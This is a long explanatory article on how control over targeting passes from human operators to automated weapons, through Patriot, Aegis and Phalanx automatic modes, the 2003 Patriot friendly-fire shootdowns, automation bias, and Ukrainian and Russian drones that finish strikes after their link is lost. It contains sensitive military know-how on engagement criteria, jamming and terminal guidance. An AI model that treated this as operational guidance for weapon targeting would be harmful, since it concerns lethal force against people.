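# Conditional transfer of control from human operators to autonomous military systems

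## What it means for control to pass from a person to a weapon

A conditional transfer of control lets a weapon or command system act without a person making each decision, as long as stated conditions hold. Navies and armies have used such arrangements since at least the 1980s, mainly to defend ships and bases against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one at a time. Drones that can find their own targets have since made such transfers an issue in other parts of warfare. Command can also pass conditionally between people. One headquarters may promise to hand command of troops to another once the second proves ready, as the United States and South Korea have been trying to do for about twenty years. All of these arrangements need someone to write the conditions and someone to judge whether they hold.

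### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the steps of an attack the detect-to-engage sequence or the kill chain. They divide it differently, but six steps cover most of it. A person or machine detects an object, identifies it, selects it as a target, decides to attack, fires, and assesses the result. Identification need not be certain. The US Department of Defense, in its dictionary of military terms, requires only a picture of the object accurate enough "to support an engagement decision".

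A person or a machine can perform any of the six steps, and machines took them over at different times. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, tells some of this history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. From the late 1950s, the American air defence network SAGE combined readings from radars around the country's edge to track aircraft, and showed its operators which defences lay within range. The machine had largely taken over detection, but the operators still decided whether to attack and gave the order.

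Later weapons also identified targets by comparing sensor readings with a stored library of approved targets, and held fire if nothing matched. A person and a weapon can even share a single step. With the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, a person picks out a group of vehicles, and the weapon flies over them and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds a vehicle on its own. For the last step, Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on parts of the chain before and after the shot.

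Whether "the machine is in control" is usually too coarse a question, because a weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not others. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, identifies two "critical functions" in which autonomy most concerns the ICRC. These are selecting a target, which includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and attacking it. An armed drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose the target and fire has considerable autonomy, but none in these two functions. A much simpler device can be autonomous in both. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979, anchored in deep water, detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo at any it identified as hostile, without human supervision.

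Such weapons were a minority when the ICRC wrote. It cites a 2017 survey in which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets on their own, while 50 used automatic recognition only to advise a person, who then decided.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), provides the most widely used definitions. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by a person. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the department dropped the word "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might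 seem.

An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can watch and stop it, but need not approve each engagement. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that a person has selected, though software may guide it to them. The person may select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general category, such as any tank of a given model.

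Work classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before activating the weapon, and as autonomous if the weapon chooses the target after a person activates it. By this test, the interceptor drones that Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026 are semi-autonomous. According to Outlook India (2026), the ministry said that an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor can then carry out the rest of the interception.

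Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about loops. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for that person to act before it goes on, "on the loop" if the weapon goes on by itself while the person watches and can abort, and "out of the loop" if neither is true. Just Security matches the first roughly to semi-autonomous systems and the second to operator-supervised ones, which leaves the third for autonomous systems that nobody supervises. But a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch is semi-autonomous because a person picked its target, even though no one is in or on the loop for the last part of its flight. The loop terms also have no agreed legal meaning, as Outlook India points out, and governments agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons only in September 2026.

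### Standing approval and mode switch

Control can pass at two different moments. The first comes long before any fighting, when an institution decides that a type of system may be fielded with a given degree of autonomy. This standing approval covers every copy of the weapon. It normally rests on test results and a legal weapons review, in which a state checks for itself whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. In the United States, senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

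The second moment comes during an operation, when a mode switch passes control over each engagement from a person to the system. The change affects one ship or one battery and may last only minutes. Two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, have had such automatic modes since the 1980s. Work stresses that both can return to human control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

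The approval sets the most control that can pass to the weapon, and the switch passes some part of it. Forces often use less autonomy than the machine is capable of. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises. But Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on every attack. The gap between use and capability can also close with little notice. The ICRC warns that a software upgrade alone could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one, so an approval needs to specify which version of the weapon it covers.

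Testing a gun and deciding when to put it in automatic mode should be considered separately, because neither makes up for a failure in the other. A captain can have a thoroughly tested gun in automatic mode at the wrong moment, and even a careful captain can do little about a gun that nobody tested properly.

### The four parts of a transfer

In a hypothetical case, a navy keeps a patrol boat near a busy shipping lane. The boat carries a gun that can shoot down drones and missiles, and a sailor normally approves each shot. Written orders allow the crew to hand over close-range defence to the gun.

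The orders must first specify which steps pass to the weapon. On this boat, the weapon takes over identification, selection, decision and firing, but only against uncrewed objects in the air within five kilometres. The crew keeps control of these steps against other boats. The ICRC found in 2019 that forces mostly confined existing autonomous weapons to a narrow task, to objects and vehicles as targets, to places with few civilians, and to short periods. It argues that such limits make the results easier to predict, though never fully predictable.

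A transfer condition is a stated fact about the system, the situation or the people that must be true before control passes. Here there are three: the gun must have passed its self-test within the last hour, at least three objects must be closing on the boat at more than 100 metres a second, and there must be no friendly or civil aircraft within ten kilometres. The self-test is a readiness criterion because it concerns how well the gun itself performs. The other two conditions concern the situation.

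A person or body, called the certifier, must then have the authority to declare that the conditions hold. On the boat, the certifier is the captain.

The last part is reversion, when control returns to a person, either by command or because a condition no longer holds. The sailor at the gun can press a stop button. The gun also leaves automatic mode after ten minutes, or as soon as an aircraft comes within ten kilometres.

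Reversion, the return of control to a person, is probably harder than it looks. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so, such as a radio link or a physical control. Even with all of these, people tend to trust the machine too much. A sudden return of control can itself be dangerous, as when an autopilot hands an aircraft back to a pilot who has lost track of its state. If the gun on the patrol boat drops out of automatic mode with two drones a kilometre away, a sailor who may have been looking at another screen has to take over.

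How much reversion to require is disputed. The ICRC regards supervision and the ability to deactivate as an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons. Work thinks such a blanket rule is unrealistic. His example is the CBU-105, whose 40 munitions strike within seconds of release, so supervising them would take 40 operators, each watching one. He adds that the rule might drive commanders back to unguided weapons, which could do more harm to bystanders. This seems right about the CBU-105, where a person has already chosen the group of vehicles to attack, but the argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets by itself.

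### Too early and too late

A crew can switch a gun to autonomous mode too early or too late. Suppose the captain switches too early, as soon as the radar shows two unidentified objects, and one of them is a rescue helicopter. The gun may shoot it down before anyone can reach the stop button.

Suppose instead that four missiles approach together at 250 metres a second. They take 20 seconds to arrive from five kilometres out. If the sailor needs eight seconds to check and approve each shot, the crew stops two missiles and the other two hit the boat. The error here is handing over control too late, or in this case not at all. Most changes to the condition that make one of these errors rarer make the other more common. The Department of Defense recognises this tension in its directive and explains that keeping failures to a minimum "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by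 never engaging targets".

The captain of the patrol boat can at least tell from the three conditions when the crew may hand over control. If the orders said only that the crew may do so "when in danger of being overwhelmed", a nervous captain could hand over when there were two objects, and a cautious one could wait until four missiles had almost reached the boat. Each could sincerely argue afterwards that the orders allowed it. A vague condition therefore permits handing over too early or too late, and makes either error hard to learn from because nobody can show that anyone broke the rule.

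The definitions of the weapons have the same weakness. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one. The swarm is semi-autonomous if the scattered tanks still count as the group that a person selected. Otherwise, it has begun choosing its own targets, though nobody decided that it should.

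Loose wording has some merit. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Precise conditions can also give the wrong result. A single missile at 1,000 metres a second would reach the patrol boat in five seconds, less time than the sailor needs to approve one shot, but control could not pass to the weapon because the condition requires three objects. However, loose wording gives more power to whoever certifies that a condition has been met, because that person in effect also writes the condition.

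### Joint and combined forces

The choice of certifier therefore matters, and it is harder when forces share a system. Joint forces come from several services of one country, such as its army and navy, and combined forces come from several countries. On the patrol boat, one captain knows the gun, sees the situation and answers for the crew, but in a joint force different people may do these things. For example, the US services certify that operators have had the right training, while combatant commanders, who lead forces from several services, use the weapons in operations.

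In September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Pentagon office for unmanned systems will handle development testing, a joint task force will handle operational testing, and the services will do most of the buying. Each of the three will therefore know something about whether a system is ready. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that combatant commanders must be able to use them in combat. This aim is sensible, but the quoted test doesn't settle how often a system may fail, against what sort of enemy, or whose verdict counts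 if a commander and a service disagree.

In a combined force from several countries, national law and national pride also complicate the transfer of control. The country that built the weapon may hold the test results, while another country's aircraft fly within the weapon's range. Allies can place troops under a shared commander by giving that commander operational control (OPCON), the authority to direct forces in operations without owning, paying or administering them. This does not settle who may declare a weapon or a headquarters ready to take over. Each government has reasons to want to make that decision itself, since its own people would suffer from a mistake.

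### Who answers for the result

Responsibility does not pass to the weapon along with the functions. By 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, had agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". Work explains that the law of war binds persons and that a weapon cannot make a legal determination. He counts activating an autonomous weapon as a decision to use force, which belongs to the human chain of command. On this view, the captain who switches the gun to automatic is answerable for that decision and its foreseeable results, and the officers who wrote the orders may be too.

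The principle is hard to apply. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether anyone could hold the commander who approved the original target responsible for unlawful attacks on what the drones found later. Operators also come to treat the machine as an authority and feel less responsible for what it does, an effect the ICRC calls the moral buffer. Work argues that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon should have enough information beforehand about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. A captain who has never seen how the gun performs when a helicopter and a drone approach together would struggle to meet that standard.

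## Air defence systems that crews can switch to automatic fire

Armed forces have used conditional transfer longest in air defence. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, estimates in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. His main example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Aegis controls a warship's longer-range missiles. Patriot is a land-based missile system that 18 countries now operate, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS. In automatic mode, all three are operator-supervised systems, which the Pentagon exempts from senior review when they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases.

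### How a crew hands over

Phalanx, a gun with its own search and tracking radars, has the simplest arrangement. In manual mode it tracks a missile and waits for a sailor's order to fire. If more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator can, in Horowitz's words, "flip on the algorithm", and the gun then aims and fires by itself. It fires only at objects that are closing fast on a course towards the ship. A sailor can stop it with a hold-fire control. Few friendly objects should ever meet these criteria because the gun's range is so short.

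Aegis reaches much further, into airspace that friendly and civil aircraft also use, so its criteria must be more selective. The crew enters them before any attack, as combinations of speed, heading, altitude and identification. One entry might cover any object below 100 metres that flies towards the ship at more than 250 metres a second and has not identified itself as friendly. An entry takes effect only when the captain, or an officer delegated by the captain, activates it. The system can then engage any object that matches the entry, while the crew still decides about everything else. The crew can deactivate the entry or block firing altogether. Activating an entry in effect means approving shots at objects that nobody has seen yet, and the soundness of that decision depends on how well the entry distinguishes missiles from other traffic.

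A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, describes how they work together. The radar detects and tracks an object, and the control station classifies it as unknown, friendly or hostile. If it classifies the object as hostile, the station's computer can send a launch command. The computer also ranks hostile targets by urgency. According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, another army manual, the system then either fires or waits for the operator's command, depending on the mode, and the operator "can override any automatic engagement decision".

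Patriot crews set identification and engagement separately, so they can keep the decision to fire while the computer identifies the target. But this gives the operator little control if the computer mislabels an aircraft as an incoming missile, because the operator then decides whether to fire based on that label.

### Hold, tight and free

What a battery may shoot at depends on its weapons control status, an order separate from the switch to automatic mode. *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on countering air and missile threats, defines this status as a measure that sets the conditions under which fighters and ground-based weapons may engage. An area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares it for a particular area and time.

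There are three statuses. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only if they are under attack or have a formal order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. These summaries come from Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*, which is less authoritative than a manual, but the Joint Chiefs use the same test for "free" to define a weapons free zone around key assets.

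"Tight" and "free" differ in whether the crew may fire on something unidentified, and the radar, computer and mode could be the same under both. If a friendly aircraft flies home with a dead transponder, a crew under "tight" must leave it alone because nobody has confirmed it as hostile, while a crew under "free" may shoot it down because nobody has confirmed it as friendly.

All three statuses have an exception for self-defence, a right that U.S. Air Force doctrine describes as inherent in all weapon control procedures. Even under "hold", the strictest status, a crew may fire at something that is attacking it. The scope of the exception therefore depends on how the crew determines that it is under attack. If a computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, "hold" does not protect that aircraft.

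The person who certifies that the conditions hold also changes with the situation. According to *FM 3-01* (2020), the Army's air defence manual, army officers command the batteries, but the area air defence commander, usually the joint force's air commander, controls their fire. That commander can delegate the authority to engage. When an air battle intensifies, the authority may pass as far down as the leader of a team with a single Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles. Delegation saves time, but the certifier may then be quite junior and may see only a small part of the airspace when it is busiest.

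### How many seconds a crew has

The argument for automatic fire rests mostly on how little time a crew has to respond. A sea-skimming missile comes over a ship's horizon roughly 25 kilometres away. If the ship first detects it at that distance, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres a second.

The crew has only part of that time to decide. In an illustrative case, the radar needs five seconds to confirm that an object is real, the crew wants to hit the missile at least five kilometres from the ship, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. These round numbers do not describe any actual system.

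| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the ship from 25 km | 83 s | 28 s |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight (5 s) | 62 s | 17 s |
| After subtracting detection (5 s) | 57 s | 12 s |

The last row shows the time left to identify the object and decide whether to fire. Tripling the missile's speed cuts this time by almost four-fifths, because detection and the interceptor's flight take as long as before.

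An alert crew can probably deal with one missile in 12 seconds, but several at once are harder. If each approval takes eight seconds, as it did for the sailor on the patrol boat, the crew can approve seven shots against the slower missiles and only one against the faster ones. The crew also has less time to recover from a miss against a faster missile. Crews like to fire, check the result and fire again if necessary, a practice the Joint Chiefs call shoot-look-shoot. If the check takes three seconds, the crew must launch the first interceptor within 51 seconds of first sighting the slower missile, but within about two seconds of first sighting the faster one, before the radar has confirmed the object.

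The case for automatic fire is strong against large numbers of fast missiles, but much weaker against a single object when the crew has a minute to decide. A Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute in March 2003.

### Two aircraft and three deaths

During the invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary and reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. However, the units could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

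In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment queried the object electronically and got no reply. The object met all the criteria, and the crew followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence.

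Patriot's criteria for recognising hostile missiles were a large part of the problem. They included flight profile and the lack of a friendly reply. Its programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, so the criteria were "very broad", and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. They were precise enough that two officers could not have read them differently, but they covered too much.

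The battery received no friendly reply from the Tornado for two separate reasons. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded signal from the ground. The Tornado's crew had checked their switches, but its IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that did not show up in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query, known as Mode 4, but lacked the codes for Mode 1, the simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The board suspected that poor communications had made it difficult for the battery to get those codes.

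The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The board described this as "autonomous" operation, which in air defence means that a unit is cut off from its superiors, not that a machine fires by itself. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly, despite its silent IFF, if they had had a better picture of the airspace.

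On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Less is public about what this crew saw. In the AI Incident Database, which lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) among its reports, the heading for the case places the pilot's death "upon approval to fire". This suggests that a person approved the shot, but a heading is weak evidence.

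The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### What the inquiries blamed

Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause, and listed the IFF failure, the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement among several factors (Caplin, 2004). The board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, several of which concern how the coalition divided its work. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while a land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's batteries. The Tornado flew the published speeds and heights for its return, but those procedures did not allow for the Patriots' positions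 and range.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls across the whole campaign. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, which the Board called "not exactly a surprise" after similar results in exercises. Second, Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that makes sense under heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

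How far an operator should trust an alarm depends on the ratio of sorties to enemy missiles as well as on the computer's accuracy. Suppose the computer mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In a war with the same number of sorties and 900 enemy missiles, the four false alarms would be less than half of one per cent of the total. An operator would be right to trust an alarm in the second war but would have good reason to doubt one in the first. The real figures were not far from the first case, since two of the eleven targets that Patriots fired on in the Defense Science Board's account were friendly aircraft.

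### Whether the supervisor was in control

Defenders of these systems often say that a supervising operator keeps control because the operator can always intervene. The crew in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado formally had this control, since it launched the missile and could have held fire.

Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's output automation bias, and the Tornado case shows some signs of it. The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. The crew in this case had about a minute to decide. Their best option was to wait a little longer, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training discouraged waiting.

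However, "bias" may be unfair to the crew. The Register described them as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology, but the inquiry considered them fully trained. They had one display, no friendly reply and a poor link to headquarters. Because almost nothing else could contradict the display, believing it was not obviously unreasonable. The Joint Chiefs write that automation lets operators "manage by exception", stepping in only when something looks wrong, but this works only if operators have some independent way to notice a problem. The Joint Chiefs also warn that automated systems are "not infallible" and that operators must maintain their awareness of the situation, but this crew never had that awareness to begin with.

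Nobody knows how much the Patriot crew's trust in the system contributed. No one has tested a more sceptical crew in the same situation, and the Defense Science Board conceded that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. The CNAS (2017) page introducing a later study of Patriot by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the deaths to "a complex mix of human and machine failures", which seems right. Still, the evidence is enough to show that being able to stop a system does not by itself give an operator control. The Tornado's crew died although a person had the authority and the time to hold fire, because identification had already passed to the computer and the person had no good way to check it.

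### The case for automatic fire

None of this shows that the automatic modes are a mistake. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or loss of life. The board admitted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range made them somewhat demanding for the crews. Switching batteries to a slower procedure after March 2003 would have put the soldiers they defended at some extra risk.

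People also misidentify aircraft without much help from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. In his CNAS paper, Robert Work blames overload, because the crew was dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once near a commercial air route. He argues that better automation for combining and processing the data might have prevented the shootdown. His example supports automating identification, because a computer can compare more data than a tired sailor can. It gives less support to automating the decision to fire, since the crew needed better information more than they needed to fire faster. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defence, examines the Patriot deaths and three airliners that air defence crews shot down, including Flight 655.

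The Defense Science Board nevertheless wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. It also expected future wars to be harder, with batteries fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. Such attacks would make oversight more difficult, because it takes seconds and a heavier attack leaves operators less time.

Some of the remedies avoid this conflict because they take effect before an engagement begins. The Defense Science Board suggested safe return corridors for aircraft. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. Narrower criteria for what counts as a missile would not slow the crew down either, although criteria that are too narrow could exclude a real one. Better data links would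 also avoid the conflict, but they have been slow to arrive. In its 2020 manual, the Army still described its air defence systems as "somewhat limited" in how far they could be networked, and was developing a new command system to fix this.

### From written rules to learned ones

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are mostly rule-based. Engineers and crews set the criteria for a threat, and the computer checks each object against them. Horowitz calls this "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI". He contrasts it with newer weapons that search an area until their image classifier, trained on pictures of targets such as Russian tanks, finds a match.

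Several of the lessons from 2003 apply to learned systems as well as rule-based ones. False alarms will outnumber real ones wherever friendly objects are common enough and enemies rare enough. An operator without independent information cannot supervise a learned system any better than a rule-based one, and may do worse if the learned system has performed impressively in tests. The operator also has the same number of seconds to decide.

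A fault is much harder to find and repair in a classifier that has learned from examples than in one that uses written criteria. After the Tornado was lost, investigators could read the criteria, see that a descending aircraft met them, and recommend tightening them. A learned classifier has no such criteria to read or rewrite, so its makers have to infer from tests what it responds to. A retrained version may also behave differently in cases that the old one handled well. Work himself cautions commanders against expecting too much of AI, because it can be brittle in unexpected circumstances.

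Patriot's programmers made its missile criteria broad enough to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world, but the Army used the system in a theatre with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. A learned classifier could fail in much the same way if it is trained on one mix of objects and used where the mix is different. A force could check for this before fighting starts by testing the system on the traffic it will meet, including friendly aircraft that do not answer identification signals.

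## Drones that complete an attack after the operator's link is lost

A Patriot or Phalanx crew sits close to its weapon and decides when to put it in automatic mode, but the pilot of an attack drone may be many kilometres away and depends on a radio link that the enemy is trying to break. Many drones in the war in Ukraine therefore carry software that can finish an attack without the pilot. The condition for transferring control can then be a physical event, the loss of the signal, which the drone's own equipment detects. Whoever enabled the software has in effect certified in advance that the condition holds, because nobody does so when the signal is lost.

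### From the pilot's mark to the strike

Jamming disrupts a drone's control signal with radio noise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report based on dozens of interviews with officials and drone makers, describes two Russian methods. Large installations jam wide areas, while portable jammers with a range of 200 or 300 metres protect single valuable objects, so a drone loses its link to the operator just before it arrives. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

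These drones usually rely on terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch of its flight. A pilot flies the drone to the area by live video, finds a target, confirms it by eye and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the marked object in the camera picture and steers towards it. The pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues towards the target without further input.

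According to CSIS, recognition software can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away in combat, well beyond the range of a portable jammer. If the link were lost 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would take 15 seconds to reach it, and nobody could call it off during that time.

The pilot has to see the target to mark it, so this kind of handover happens while the link still works. A person chooses to switch modes, and losing the link only removes the option of taking back control. In other designs, losing the link triggers the handover. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert describes an onboard control system that can take over once contact is lost and continue with its programmed functions.

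The moment when a link is lost can be unclear, because a signal may fade and return several times before it disappears. If the software takes control after every one-second dropout, it will sometimes do so while the pilot could still have steered. If it waits ten seconds, a drone at the same speed flies 200 metres with nobody in control and may hit a tree. Choosing the delay involves the same trade-off between too early and too late that the captain of the patrol boat faced, but an engineer makes the choice, perhaps months before the flight.

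### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

The best available figures come from CSIS's interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies. The interviewees agreed that about 10 to 20 per cent of drone attacks succeeded without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80 per cent succeeded with it. Nobody measured these rates in a trial, and some of the companies sell the guidance. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, although its ranges imply a gain of between three and a half and eight times.

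The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help, so guidance might only double their rate. "Success" is also loosely defined, since pilots expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, where it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily the tank's weakest part.

More recent evidence is thinner. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that terminal guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. One of these is the Hornet, which Ukrainian forces use against supply convoys. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones, which claims that the Hornet's success rate is above 80 per cent. The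 channel has little reason to exaggerate the Hornet's success, but Russian observers may never learn of drones that failed to arrive, which would inflate the rate.

Pilots' accounts also suggest that terminal guidance helps. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which draws on Reuters, a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and says there was "absolutely no way" he could have done it without the extra guidance. It is reasonable to conclude that terminal guidance helps a great deal against jamming, but not to rely on any particular percentage. None of these figures measures how often guided drones hit the wrong target.

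### Following a chosen target and finding a new one

Once a pilot has identified a truck, decided to attack it and marked it as the target, the drone's software takes over the steering and the final approach. Under the US definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall it, because a person selected the target. Homing missiles are semi-autonomous for the same reason.

A drone that flies into an area and attacks any object of a kind it was trained to recognize is an autonomous weapon system. People choose only the area and the kinds of object, and the software takes over identifying targets, selecting them and deciding to attack.

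A drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot already marked can look the same from outside as one that chose its own target, since in both cases nobody is in contact with the drone when it hits. Descriptions of the war in Ukraine often leave it unclear which one happened. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle until they attack) that release force without human approval in the final stage. This could describe either kind of drone.

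It is therefore hard to say how often drones actually search for targets on their own. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets independently. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published that June, likewise said drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in "autonomous mode" as early as 2024. It also reports that Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. These accounts are compatible if the 2024 attacks were rare experiments, or if "autonomous mode" meant terminal guidance.

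A drone designed only to follow a chosen target can also end up selecting a new one. Suppose a marked truck drives behind a barn and a similar truck comes out on the other side. Software that tries to regain a lost target may lock on to the wrong truck, even though nobody gave the drone an area to search. Whether a drone attacks only what a person has chosen therefore depends partly on what its software does when it loses sight of the target.

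### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

In August the New York Times reported that software on the drone had been choosing the final target. Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), describes how Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators think such drones work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. As it approaches, its software searches for something it has been trained to recognise, in this case probably propane tanks, and the drone attacks it.

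The investigators say that these drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, so Russian forces had in effect accepted before launch that nobody would supervise the attack. The software took over the choice of final target when the drone neared the petrol station, and no operator could regain control at any point after take-off.

The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is fairly strong. About six flew together, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, makes clear that a missing antenna does not by itself prove that a drone chose its target, because the drone could have followed a programmed route. The evidence that the drones chose their targets comes from their small Nvidia computers, called Jetson Orins. The contents were not encrypted,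 and Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed what kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack.

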